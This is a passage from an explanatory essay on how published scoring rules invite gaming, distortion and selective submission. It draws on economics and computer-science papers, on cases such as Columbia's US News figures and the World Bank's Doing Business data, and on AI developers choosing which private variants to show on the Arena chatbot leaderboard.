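Wang and Huang also assume that each quality needs its own effort, which is doubtful because the same work often improves several qualities. They accept that this overlap would reduce the distortion, but say that some would remain unless scored and omitted qualities moved together perfectly. A classroom example in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) suggests otherwise.

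A teacher wants students to learn but sees only their test and homework marks. Suppose an hour of studying adds 1 point to both marks, an hour of cheating adds 1.5 points to the test mark only, and an hour of copying answers from the internet adds 1.5 points to the homework mark only. If the grade depends only on the test, cheating raises it more per hour than studying does. If the two marks have equal weight, an hour of studying adds 1 point to the grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 0.75. Students then spend all their time studying, even though the grade doesn't measure learning directly. Any weight on the test between one third and two thirds has the same effect.

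If each shortcut adds 3 points an hour, no choice of weights will make studying the better option. Half an hour of cheating and half an hour of copying add 1.5 points to each mark, while an hour of study adds only 1. The student therefore scores higher by taking the shortcuts under any rule that rewards higher marks.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if students can convert the desired effort into other effort that gives better marks, no rule that rewards higher marks can induce the desired effort. Otherwise, some weighted sum can induce it, and the evaluator can compute suitable weights efficiently. More complicated formulas therefore can't induce any effort that a weighted sum can't. A funder whose weights fail this test needs to measure something else or make the shortcuts less productive.

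This result applies to a single student or a group who all face the same options. Ahmadi and colleagues report Alon and colleagues' finding that other formulas can do better than weighted sums when people differ in how their effort turns into marks. Suppose one student gains 3 points an hour from cheating and 1.1 from copying, while another gains 1.1 from cheating and 3 from copying. The first studies only if the test's weight is below one third, and the second only if it is above two thirds, so no single weight gets both to study. But if the grade is the lower of the two marks, both do best by studying.

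Kleinberg and Raghavan also assume that people know the rule and want the highest possible score. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) covers people who may not fully understand the rule or how their work affects their score, and who want only to pass with reasonably high probability.

### Why one number can't protect every criterion

An evaluator might want the stronger guarantee that nothing it cares about gets worse whenever the score goes up. In *Score Design for Multi-Criteria Incentivization*, Kabra, Karzand and colleagues (2024) worked out how many numbers an agency would have to publish to guarantee this. They were motivated by hospital ratings, and mention that after the healthcare company PacifiCare began rewarding hospitals for certain procedures in 2003, several aspects of care that the scheme left out got worse.

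In the first example, death rates from pneumonia and from COVID-19 always rise and fall together. The agency can publish either one as its score, because a hospital can't improve one without improving the other.

The second example pairs pneumonia deaths with excessive antibiotic use, where improving one measure worsens the other. Suppose that a two-point improvement on deaths always lowers the antibiotics score by one point. With equal weights, a hospital raises its score by prescribing more antibiotics. If antibiotics have more than twice the weight of deaths, it raises its score by prescribing fewer, even though more patients die. At exactly twice the weight, neither change affects the score. Since no choice of weights discourages both changes, the agency has to publish both numbers.

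Kabra and colleagues prove that the number of scores an agency needs depends on how its metrics can vary. If all the metrics can vary independently, the agency needs as many scores as metrics. The funder's three criteria can vary independently, so no single weighted sum of them can guarantee that a higher total means a larger benefit.

A single score can still provide a weaker guarantee. If every weight is positive, a hospital that reaches the highest possible score can't improve one metric without making another worse. The weighted sum therefore prevents waste among the criteria it includes, but which of them the hospital sacrifices depends on the weights and the hospital's costs. An evaluator who accepts those trade-offs can rely on the score alone, but has to check separately any criterion that must not decline.

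## Faked or distorted measurements

An applicant can also raise a mark by distorting a measurement without improving what it measures. They can rewrite a benefit forecast, or move spending between credit cards, as in the earlier loan example, which can lower the share of each limit in use and so raise the credit score. Some people simply give false answers. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a study in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey, to look poorer.

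### Weight times ability

*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) treats each measured feature as the sum of an intrinsic level, which is what the evaluator would see without cheating, and a distortion, d. Distorting a feature by d has a cost of d² ÷ (2a), where a is the proposer's ability to distort that feature. This is the earlier cost of effort with 1 ÷ a in place of c, so by the same reasoning the proposer chooses d = w × a. Unlike real work, distortion adds nothing to V. It raises the total score by w × d, which equals w² × a, so doubling a weight quadruples the inflation.

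Suppose every applicant to the funder has an ability of 20 on benefit, which has a weight of 0.5. Each exaggerates benefit by 10 points and gains 5 points of score. If the funder knows this, it can raise the approval cutoff from 70 to 75 and make the same decisions it would have made if the applicants had been honest. The exaggeration wastes the applicants' time, but the funder loses no information.

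Suppose one applicant has an ability to exaggerate of 40, and another refuses to exaggerate and so in effect has an ability of zero. The first gains 10 points and the second gains none, so a project worth 62 and a project worth 72 both score 72. Subtracting the average inflation of 5 points gives both a score of 67, which overrates the first and underrates the second. The funder can't tell a good project described honestly from a mediocre one that was exaggerated, and having more applicants doesn't help.

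Distortion does harm only when total inflation differs between proposers. Ball shows that no information is lost if every proposer's distortions add the same amount to the estimate, even if they distort different features. Under the funder's weights, an ability of 4 on benefit and an ability of 25 on evidence each add one point, so an applicant with only one of these abilities would still rank correctly against an applicant with only the other.

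Goodhart returned to the problem with Hennessy in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023), which studies predictions fitted to clean data and then applied to people who manipulate their features at a known cost. It gives a procedure that makes some of these predictions manipulation-proof. Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, note that most of that analysis concerns manipulation that loses no information once the evaluator accounts for it. They study the harder case, where people differ in their ability to manipulate and the evaluator doesn't know who has it.

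### Why an evaluator should underuse its data

Suppose the funder scores a single feature whose intrinsic level is V itself. V and the ability to distort both have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated. The funder estimates V as w times the observed feature, plus a constant that makes the estimates right on average. The mean squared error, which is the average squared gap between the estimate and V, is then

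(1 − w)² + w⁴.

The first term is the error from giving real differences less than full weight, and the second is the error from uneven distortion.

| How the funder sets the weight | Weight | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the feature | 0 | 1.00 |
| Assumes that nobody distorts | 1 | 1.00 |
| Refits until the weight matches behaviour | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commits to the most accurate weight | 0.59 | 0.29 |

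The feature measured V perfectly before the funder used it, but at full weight it is no better than having no measurement.

A funder that notices the problem might collect new data and refit the formula. When applicants respond to a weight of w, the best-fitting weight is 1 ÷ (1 + w²). Starting from a weight of 1, the funder would move to 0.5, then 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, and settle at about 0.68, where refitting no longer changes the weight. Frankel and Kartik call this a fixed point.

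They prove that the funder can do better with a weight below the fixed point. At the fixed point, the funder already makes the best use of the data it has, so a slightly lower weight barely reduces accuracy. The lower weight also makes applicants distort less, and the gain from better data is larger than that loss. The best weight is about 0.59.

A weight of 0.59 is hard to stick to. Once applicants have submitted data under it, the weight that best fits those data is 0.74, and switching would cut the error from 0.29 to 0.26. But if applicants expect the switch, they distort their data more from the start and the advantage disappears. A funder therefore has to commit in advance to a lower weight than will seem justified once the data are in. A bank in a competitive market may be unable to do this, because it would lose out to rivals that made full use of the same credit data. Frankel and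 Kartik suggest that reducing the weight in such a market might require government intervention.

In this example, most of the improvement comes from taking distortion into account, which cuts the error from 1 to 0.32. Commitment cuts it by only another 0.03. Larger rewards can increase the error by more than commitment reduces it. If the award becomes twice as valuable to applicants, they distort twice as much at any given weight, and even the best committed weight, now 0.42, leaves an error of 0.46.

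Under Frankel and Kartik's result, the best weight isn't always below 1. If the better applicants are worse at distorting, exaggeration narrows the visible gap between good and bad projects. When distortion is also mild, the best weight can be above 1, to widen the gap again, though it is still below any positive fixed point. The result can also reverse if the evaluator values the ability to distort. For example, a college might want students who are good at preparing for tests because they may also do well in its courses.

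Repeatedly refitting a rule doesn't always lead to stable weights. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, simulate a rule with three features, one of them predictive but easy to manipulate. They chose the numbers so that manipulation would do great harm. Each refitted rule had a squared error below 2 on the data used to fit it and above 1,000 once people responded to it, and the weights kept swinging. A rule designed to account for the response had an error of about 7 in both cases. An evaluator that tests a new formula only on last year's applications could miss this kind of failure.

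### Scores that someone else acts on

One organisation often computes the score while another makes the decision, as when a bank uses a credit score from FICO, the dominant American scoring company. Ball asks what weights the scoring company should choose if it wants the bank's decisions to be accurate but can't control them.

If the score uses only one feature, the company can't improve on publishing the data, because when it shrinks the weight to discourage distortion, the bank scales the score back up. With several features, the bank can't work out from the total how much each one contributed, so the company has some room to adjust their relative weights.

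Suppose two features each measure V with an independent error of variance 1, and V also has a variance of 1. The ability to distort has a standard deviation of 1 on the first feature and 2 on the second. Ball's formulas give the following weights and errors.

| Arrangement | First weight | Second weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank assumes that nobody distorts | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.395 |
| Bank sees both features | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.377 |
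| Bank sees only the score | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.376 |
| Bank commits to its own rule | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.375 |

If the bank could see the features behind the published score, it would prefer weights of 0.33 and 0.29. The score therefore overweights the first feature and underweights the second, which discourages people from distorting the second. If the company had only lowered the second weight, the score would understate the differences between borrowers, and the bank would scale it back up. Raising the first weight keeps the score correct on average, so the bank has no reason to adjust it.

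Ball finds that a feature is underweighted more when people's ability to distort it varies widely, and less when it is a noisy measure of quality. Every feature keeps a positive weight, he finds, as long as the features' errors are unrelated. Dropping every feature that looks easy to fake is therefore a poor rule, because a feature that everyone fakes equally can still be informative. But choosing the best weights brings only a tiny gain here, less than 0.001 over publishing both features, and an evaluator would need good estimates of how the ability to distort varies to achieve it.

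### Gaming or improvement?

Computer scientists study these problems under the name strategic classification, after a 2016 paper of that title by Moritz Hardt, Nimrod Megiddo, Christos Papadimitriou and Mary Wootters. The evaluator announces a rule for accepting or rejecting people, who then change their features if acceptance is worth more to them than the expense or effort of changing. According to Björkegren and colleagues, Hardt and his co-authors explored how gaming could make such rules less accurate. They also showed that finding a nearly optimal rule is in general NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm can do it quickly for large problems, and gave an efficient method for certain types of expense or effort.

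When gaming a score is equally hard for everyone, a higher cutoff can correct for it. Suppose a bank wants to lend to people whose true score is at least 70, and anyone would find it worthwhile to add up to 8 points by moving spending between cards to get a loan. A cutoff of 78 then accepts exactly the right people. But Ahmadi and colleagues point out that a rule like this can discourage real improvement. Someone at 65 might have become creditworthy by taking a money-management course worth 5 points. To reach 78, that person would have to take the course and also add 8 points by moving spending, and the loan isn't worth doing both. The bank classifies everyone correctly but ends up with fewer good borrowers than it could have had.

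Much of this literature treats every response to a rule as gaming, but some of it, including Kleinberg and Raghavan's work on effort, allows that some responses are real improvements. The evaluator usually sees only the resulting feature, not how the person produced it. John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt argued in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2020) that distinguishing gaming from improvement is a causal problem. A bank, for example, would have to know whether changing a feature changes the chance of repayment, which a correlation in past loans can't show.

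One response is to score only features that plausibly cause the outcome. Björkegren and colleagues object that this assumes the chosen features can't be manipulated and all others can be manipulated effortlessly, when most behaviour can be manipulated with some effort. They also note that manipulation can occasionally help the evaluator. If the people the evaluator wants to accept can raise a feature more easily than others can, a high value is evidence in an applicant's favour. Whether studying for a test is gaming therefore depends on what a college wants to learn from the result, and the college must decide that before it can set the test's weight.

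### A field experiment in Kenya

Digital lenders in Kenya base lending decisions partly on how applicants use their phones, and borrowers have learned to exploit this. In one reported case, a man used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's algorithm, took $30,000 in a day and disappeared. Björkegren and colleagues tested a manipulation-resistant rule on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid participants according to what an app inferred about them.

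The app recorded more than 1,000 indicators of phone use. In some weeks participants got a fixed payment whatever they did, which showed their ordinary behaviour. In others they were given a simple challenge, such as earning 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call, up to 250 shillings. The researchers varied the rewarded behaviour and the rate at random to estimate how hard each behaviour was to change. On their scale, the difficulty was 0.03 for sending a text, 0.48 for making a call and 1.11 for receiving one. People at the 90th percentile of ability found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as people at the 10th.

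The researchers then built two weighted sums for each of several traits, such as income and intelligence, using at most three behaviours in each sum. The standard rule used LASSO, a common regression method that drops weak predictors, and assumed that behaviour would stay the same. The robust rule used the estimated costs to predict how people would respond. For income, the standard rule added 0.63 shillings per outgoing call, deducted 0.40 per outgoing text and added 0.07 per incoming text. The robust rule lowered the weight on outgoing calls to 0.54 and cut the deduction for outgoing texts much more, to 0.11. It also replaced incoming texts with texts in the evening, which are harder to manipulate.

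In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they were, for example, high earners. Some saw only the target, while others also saw the weights and got a calculator for trying out different behaviour. The app explained the formula in ordinary language, and nobody who had seen the weights for a trait later got a challenge for that trait with the weights hidden (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight 2026, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, online appendix). The table gives the typical gap between what the rule paid people and what their actual traits warranted, averaged over all traits.

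| Condition | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary behaviour | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Rewarded, weights secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Rewarded, weights disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the weights raised the standard rule's error by 23%. The robust rule with disclosed weights had only 9.3% more error than the standard rule with secret weights. When the weights were disclosed, the 51-cent difference in error between the two rules was statistically significant (p = 0.021). When nobody had a reason to manipulate, the robust rule's error was 8 cents higher than the standard rule's.

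This is good evidence that an evaluator can measure the costs of manipulation and use them to improve a published formula, but the setting was easy in some ways. The rewards were at most about $10 a week, and phone use predicted income and intelligence only weakly, explaining about 3% of the variation. For income alone, the robust rule's advantage was 19 cents and could easily have been chance (p = 0.495). The behavioural model also apparently overestimated how much damage people would do to the standard rule. It predicted an error of $7.78 for that rule when disclosed, but the actual error was $4.64. Its prediction of $4.02 for the robust rule was close.

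Few funders could run months of experiments before setting their weights, so the researchers also asked 171 people, including academics, research staff and online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to each incentive. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations, rules based on the guesses still did substantially better than the standard rule for one of two traits and performed almost the same for the other.

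### Columbia's class sizes

In the experiment, the researchers could compare the app's guesses with their own data on each person's traits. Evaluators who rely on self-reported data may have nothing to check it against. *US News & World Report* ranks American universities by a weighted score that uses many figures the universities supply. Ball mentions that law schools have hired their own graduates to do better in its rankings. Those schools had to create the jobs, whereas a university can change a reported figure at almost no cost.

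In 2021 *US News* ranked Columbia University joint second in the country. In *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking* (2022), Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor there, checked the university's figures against other records. Columbia had reported that 82.5% of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students. Using its online class directory, Thaddeus estimated the share at between 62.7% and 66.9%. He also disputed Columbia's claim that all its full-time faculty had the highest degree in their field, and its reported spending on instruction, which exceeded that of Harvard, Yale and Princeton combined.

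Columbia acknowledged in September 2022 that it had used outdated or incorrect methods. Its revised figures were 57.1% for small classes and 95.3% for faculty with the highest degree. *US News* ranked it 18th that month, but Columbia had not submitted data that year, so the magazine used other sources. The fall in rank therefore doesn't show how much effect the wrong figures had.

None of this proves that anyone at Columbia meant to deceive. The score is less accurate either way, because a university that counts its classes generously outranks an equally good one that counts them strictly. Class size made up 8% of the total, and shrinking hundreds of real classes would have required more teachers and rooms. Thaddeus could find the discrepancy because the class directory was public and Columbia had compiled it for another purpose, and *US News* could have made the same comparison.

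### Pressure inside the World Bank

In the models above, whoever computes the score wants it to be accurate. The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked 190 economies by how easy their regulations made it to run a business, averaging each economy's scores on ten topics. Governments wanted to rank well, and some were also important to the Bank as shareholders or clients.

*Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (2021), written by the law firm WilmerHale for the World Bank's board, found that senior Bank leaders and their aides pressed the *Doing Business* team to improve China's position in the 2018 edition. In a late draft, China had fallen from 78th to 85th. The Bank was then negotiating an increase in its capital, in which China was a key participant. Staff first tested changes to the method, including ways of counting Hong Kong's results,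 but eventually kept the method and altered China's data on starting a business, legal rights in lending and paying taxes. China's score rose by less than one point out of 100, and the published report ranked it 78th. The Bank's chief executive at the time rejected the findings about her own role. The board of the International Monetary Fund, which she later led, said that the evidence did not conclusively show that she had acted improperly.

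The Bank had already published corrections in December 2020. They returned China to 85th in the 2018 edition and moved Saudi Arabia from 62nd to 63rd in the 2020 edition. They also raised Azerbaijan, whose rank the irregularities had lowered, from 34th to 28th. The Bank discontinued the report in September 2021.

Better weights wouldn't have solved this problem. In Frankel and Kartik's model, the evaluator has to resist changing the formula after seeing the data, but is tempted to do so only to make the score more accurate. At the Bank, people who already knew the results had reasons to want different ones, and could change either the formula or the data. An evaluator in that position has to settle the method before anyone sees the rankings, and let outsiders check the data against its sources.

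## Choosing which proposals to put forward

A proposer can exploit the rule with true figures by choosing what to submit, and checking the data against its sources won't prevent this. Suppose a laboratory has two low-risk projects ready for the funder. One would score 90 and the other only 72, but the second would keep the laboratory's expensive new microscope busy. Both would pass the cutoff of 70, so the laboratory submits the second, and the funder never hears about the better one.

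The funder could raise the cutoff to 80, which would make this laboratory submit its better project. But another laboratory whose only project scores 72 would then get nothing, even though the funder would have been glad to support it.

### Two mergers and two tests

Armstrong and Vickers analysed this trade-off in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (2008). They started from merger control, where a competition authority approves or blocks mergers that firms propose. The authority can approve any merger whose combined effect on firms and consumers is positive (a total-welfare test), or only mergers that don't harm consumers (a consumer test).

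In their model, a project gives the proposer a gain of u. The evaluator wants to maximize V = v + αu, where v is the part of the project's value that matters only to the evaluator and α is the weight it gives the proposer's gain. When the evaluator is a merger authority, α = 1 means it cares equally about firms and consumers, and α = 0 means it cares only about consumers. The authority can verify u and v for the merger a firm proposes, but it doesn't know which other mergers the firm could have proposed.

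Suppose α = 1 and a firm can always carry out merger 1 but only sometimes has merger 2 available as well.

| | Firm's gain (u) | Consumers' gain (v) | Total | Total-welfare test | Consumer test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger 1 | 10 | −2 | 8 | Pass | Fail |
| Merger 2 | 5 | 6 | 11 | Pass | Pass |

Under the total-welfare test, the firm always proposes merger 1, because it earns 10 from that merger and only 5 from merger 2. The total gain is 8. Under the consumer test, the firm proposes merger 2 if it is available, for a total gain of 11, and otherwise proposes nothing. If merger 2 is available with probability p, the average gain under the consumer test is 11p, which is more than 8 when p is above 8/11, or about 73%. An authority that values firms' profits as much as consumers' gains may therefore do better with a test that ignores profits.

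The same is true of a weighted score. Suppose the authority approves any merger for which v + βu is at least zero. Setting β = 1 would match its goal, but any β below 0.2 blocks merger 1 and still allows merger 2. In the earlier model of effort, the ideal weights equaled the evaluator's true values, but here the evaluator gains by giving the proposer's benefit less than its true weight.

The consumer test can also forgo large gains in total welfare. Armstrong and Vickers cite a point by the economists Farrell and Katz about mergers between competitors that save only fixed costs, such as the cost of a second head office. These savings don't lower prices, so such mergers can only harm consumers. A consumer test would block all of them, including those that raise total welfare.

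### Why the best rule rejects some good projects

Armstrong and Vickers then found that the best rule of any shape is to approve a project when v is at least a threshold, r(u), that depends on u. The proposer chooses by u alone, so among projects with the same u, the evaluator may as well approve those with the highest v.

An evaluator who forgot that proposers choose what to submit would set r(u) = −αu, which approves every project with a V of zero or more. If proposers sometimes have more than one project, the best threshold is higher than −αu for every u above zero. The evaluator should therefore reject some projects they would prefer to no project.

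To see why, suppose a project is worth only 0.1 to the evaluator, and there is a 10% chance that the proposer also has a second acceptable project, worth 5 to the evaluator on average, which the proposer likes less. Rejecting the first project loses 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and gains 4.9 in the tenth, for an average gain of 0.4. Rejection is more worthwhile when the proposer's gain from the first project is large, because the proposer then prefers it to more of its other projects and would otherwise hold those back. The gap between r(u) and −αu therefore widens as u rises.

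In one of their examples, u is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, v is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1, and the two are unrelated. The number of projects available to the proposer is random (it follows a Poisson distribution) with an average of m. If the evaluator cares only about v, the best threshold is

r(u) = mu ÷ (4 + mu).

When there are four projects on average, a project that gives the proposer 1 needs a v of at least 0.5, although any positive v would benefit the evaluator. When there are 20 on average, it needs a v of at least 0.83.

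If the evaluator has α = 1 instead, the best threshold is zero for every u when m is exactly 4. In that case, an authority whose goal is total welfare should use the consumer test. If firms have fewer options on average, the authority should tolerate some harm to consumers in return for large profits, and if they have more, it should be stricter than the consumer test.

How strict an evaluator should be therefore depends on how much choice proposers have. A funder might reasonably demand more from a large institute that picks from fifty internal ideas than from a researcher who has only one. The funder can be more lenient if proposers tend to prefer the projects it values. But applying the model requires knowing roughly how many options proposers have and how good those options are, which is hard to learn from submissions alone.

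The evaluator also has to keep to the rule when it seems wasteful. A firm with only merger 1 can truthfully tell the authority that it has no alternative, and the authority would then gain 8 by making an exception. But if it did, firms that also had merger 2 would make the same claim. Frankel and Kartik's evaluator was similarly tempted to abandon a low weight after seeing the data.

The authority could instead ask proposers to reveal all their options. This would work if it could check each option and knew that every firm had exactly two, because it could insist on seeing both and choose the better one. Armstrong and Vickers point out that this fails when the number is uncertain or when firms can invent options. A firm asked for two mergers could add a decoy that is slightly worse for everyone than its favourite, a tactic that would not help it against a fixed threshold.

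In some cases the authority could do better by approving some projects at random. Suppose it approves merger 1 with a probability just under one half. A firm with both mergers then proposes merger 2, because gaining 5 for certain is better than a slightly less than even chance of gaining 10. A firm with only merger 1 still gets it approved almost half the time. The average total gain is about 11p + 4(1 − p), which beats the consumer test whenever p is below 1 and the total-welfare test whenever p is above 4/7, or about 57%. This works only if a firm that is refused merger 1 can't then propose merger 2. Armstrong and Vickers acknowledge that random schemes can help but find it hard to imagine an evaluator committing to one.

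### When proposers have to search

Strict rules can also discourage proposers from searching for projects when searching takes effort. Suppose the authority cares only about consumers. The firm can pay 3 to search once, and is equally likely to find merger 1 or merger 2. If the authority will approve only merger 2, the firm's expected profit before the search cost is 2.5, so it doesn't search and consumers get nothing. If the authority will approve either merger, that expected profit rises to 7.5 and the firm searches. Consumers then lose 2 if it finds merger 1 and gain 6 if it finds merger 2, an average gain of 2, so the authority does better by promising to approve either merger, even though merger 1 harms consumers.

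In Armstrong and Vickers' fuller search model, the proposer can keep looking until it finds a project that it likes and the evaluator will accept. The best threshold is then a straight line. The table applies their formula to the same ranges of u and v as before, assuming that the evaluator cares only about v and that neither side minds waiting.

| Cost of finding each project | Lowest acceptable v when u = 0 | Lowest acceptable v when u = 1 |
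|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 0.63 | −0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | −0.52 |

When the search cost is low, the evaluator can wait for a nearly perfect project. At a search cost of 0.3 per project, the evaluator should accept a loss of up to 0.52 on the projects the proposer likes most, because the hope of finding one keeps the proposer searching. It should still reject a project with a v of 0.4 that gives the proposer nothing, since the proposer will go on to find another.

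The evaluator should give the proposer's gain more weight than it has in the goal if both sides are very impatient and stricter rules reduce search, but less weight in the merger example. A funder whose applicants already have many ideas would therefore be wrong to copy the rule of a funder trying to attract people into a neglected field, even if the two had the same goal. Both models also leave out payments for choosing a better project. Armstrong and Vickers (2010) consider such payments in the published version, *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*.

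### Pandering

In the merger example, the firm and the authority disagree about which merger is better. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2010) shows that proposers may put forward the wrong project even when both sides would agree on the right one.

In one model, an adviser knows how good each project is and recommends one to an evaluator, who sees only some of each project's traits. For example, a university department knows the quality of a job candidate's research, while the dean sees only the CV. Both gain the same amount from whichever project the evaluator accepts. They disagree only about the evaluator's outside option, such as hiring nobody and saving the money, which is worth something to the evaluator and nothing to the adviser. The adviser panders by recommending a project that looks better when another would be better for both.

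In the main example, project one is equally likely to be worth anything from 1/3 to 4/3, and project two anything from 0 to 1. If the adviser always recommends the better project, project one is worth 0.91 on average when recommended, and project two is worth 0.78. If the outside option is worth less than 0.78, the evaluator accepts either recommendation, so the adviser has no reason to be dishonest.

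If the outside option is worth 0.80, the evaluator would accept an honest recommendation of project one but reject an honest recommendation of project two, so the adviser would recommend project one even when project two was better. In the best outcome that the adviser and evaluator can sustain, the adviser recommends project two only when it is at least 20% better than project one, and the evaluator accepts it 83% of the time. This selectivity makes project two worth exactly 0.80 on average when recommended, so the evaluator is willing to accept it some of the time.

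Suppose project one is worth 0.85 and project two 0.95. Recommending project two gives the adviser an 83% chance of 0.95, or 0.79 on average, while recommending project one gives 0.85 for certain. So the adviser recommends project one, even though both sides would prefer project two and both projects beat the outside option.

Che and colleagues' formulas give the following results as the outside option improves.

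| Value of outside option | Chance of accepting project two | How much better project two must be | Evaluator's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 100% | Any amount | 0.883 |
| 0.80 | 83% | 20% | 0.878 |
| 0.85 | 61% | 65% | 0.859 |
| 0.90 | 0% | Never accepted | 0.900 |

A better outside option makes the evaluator worse off between the first row and the third, because the adviser panders more. Once the outside option is worth more than about 0.86, the evaluator ignores the advice and always takes the outside option.

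The evaluator could avoid pandering by promising to accept whatever the adviser recommends. The adviser would then always choose the better project, and the evaluator would gain 0.883 on average whatever the outside option was worth. That is more than the evaluator gains in the second and third rows, but not the fourth. The promise is hard to keep, because an evaluator with an outside option worth 0.80 would still want to reject project two after an honest recommendation. It is also riskier with an adviser who has favourites, such as a consultant who earns more from some projects than others.

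Another remedy is for the evaluator to commit to not seeing the traits that make one project look better. In the hiring case, the dean could ask for the department's recommendation without the candidates' CVs. Che and colleagues find that an evaluator may prefer this, even though the missing information could have helped it decide whether to rely on the adviser at all.

Pandering can help the option that looks worse. If the department always recommended the best candidate, a dean with a good enough outside option would never hire anyone from a less prestigious university. But if the department recommends such candidates only when they are clearly better, the dean sometimes accepts one.

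### Private variants on a chatbot ranking

AI developers also choose which of their models to put forward. Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, is a public ranking of chatbots. Visitors type in a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena calculates scores from the votes, adjusting statistically for the strength of each model's opponents. Developers can test unreleased variants under anonymous labels and don't have to publish the scores of the ones they drop.

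In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted the private variants on the ranking between January and March 2025. They found 27 from Meta, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Meta's total was 43 when they included Arena's separate ranking for models that process images. According to the paper's conference abstract, one developer tested 27 private variants before making a single model public, and that model took second place. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the ranking.

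The researchers also tested how much a developer could gain by submitting more than one variant. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model, each slightly better on some internal tests, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the gap between them was noise. This is correct, but a developer that publishes only the higher score benefits from the noise. The margins were about 20 points either way. If they are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The two figures are compatible because the error shrinks as votes accumulate. Arena adds that the gain disappears as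 people cast new votes after the model's release.

A simulation in the paper is weaker evidence. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objects that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily.

New votes correct for luck, but they don't remove an advantage from real differences between variants. If a developer picks the variant with the most flattering style, later voters may like it as much as the first ones did. In a statement reported by The Decoder, Arena called it "a positive thing" if testing helps developers suit the preferences of millions of people. This defence is reasonable if the goal is to find the chatbot that voters prefer. It is less convincing if readers treat the ranking as a measure of accuracy or general ability,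 because the developer may have passed over a more accurate or capable variant.

The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew they could test several at once. Arena says that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024, that any developer can submit as many variants as its capacity allows, and that it tested nine for Cohere. Even if the same rules apply to everyone, a company with 27 variants ready gains more from being able to choose than a laboratory with one.

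Private testing also gives developers more of the questions that visitors ask. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena points out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions marked by a language model, so the result doesn't show how much the model would have gained with human voters.

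Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and limit each developer to a fixed number of variants, such as three at a time. Arena instead announced, in the September 18, 2025, entry of its *Leaderboard Changelog*, a "preliminary" label for the scores of any model that was anonymous during testing and later released. The label stays until the model collects enough new votes.

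Singh and colleagues had also raised the problem that the ranked model might not be the one the public could use, and Arena addressed this with a further change. Under the April 2026 version of its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a developer that wants a score published shortly before a model's general release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. If the released model differs, Arena removes the tested model from the ranking.

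The later policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* keeps both changes. It still lets developers test several variants, with no fixed limit on the number, and provides for Arena to share the results with them privately. Readers can't correct for this selection without knowing how many variants a developer tried, and the policy doesn't require anyone to disclose that.

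## Cutoffs and tiers

A cutoff gives applicants just below it a strong reason to raise their scores, but most others have no reason to. The funder treats all scores of 70 or more alike, so the laboratory with two projects lost nothing by submitting the one that scored 72 instead of the one that scored 90.

Suppose each added point of score takes 1 unit of effort, approval is worth 6 units of effort to every applicant, and proposals below 70 get nothing. An applicant at 66 needs only 4 units to reach 70, so it raises its score. An applicant at 62 would need 8, so it doesn't. Every applicant between 64 and 70 moves to exactly 70, which leaves a gap just below the cutoff and a spike at it. Economists call this pattern bunching.

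With five proposals at each point of the scale, about 30 move, at a total cost of about 90. Their honest scores average 67, so if the extra points are exaggeration, the funder approves 30 projects it meant to turn down. Raising the cutoff to 76 would correct this only if everyone could exaggerate at the same cost, as in the earlier bank example.

Extra points help an applicant only if they lift it over the cutoff. If the cutoff is 70, an applicant gains nothing by improving from 50 to 60 or from 75 to 85. One that is still planning its project might aim for 70 instead of 85 to save money. The weights still affect which criterion an applicant works on if it can reach the cutoff by improving.

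### Smoothing the cutoff

The funder could instead make the chance of approval rise evenly from 0% at a score of 60 to 100% at a score of 80. Each extra point in that range then adds 5 percentage points to the chance of an award worth 6. An applicant therefore gains 0.3 on average from an extra point that still costs 1, so no applicant has reason to raise their score.

Adding tiers only partly solves the problem. Suppose the funder still approves proposals that score 70 or more, but now sends those scoring from 50 to just under 70 to its review panel. If applicants value approval at 6 and a place in review at 2, reaching 70 gains them only 4 more than review would. Fewer applicants then try to reach 70, but some now try to reach 50.

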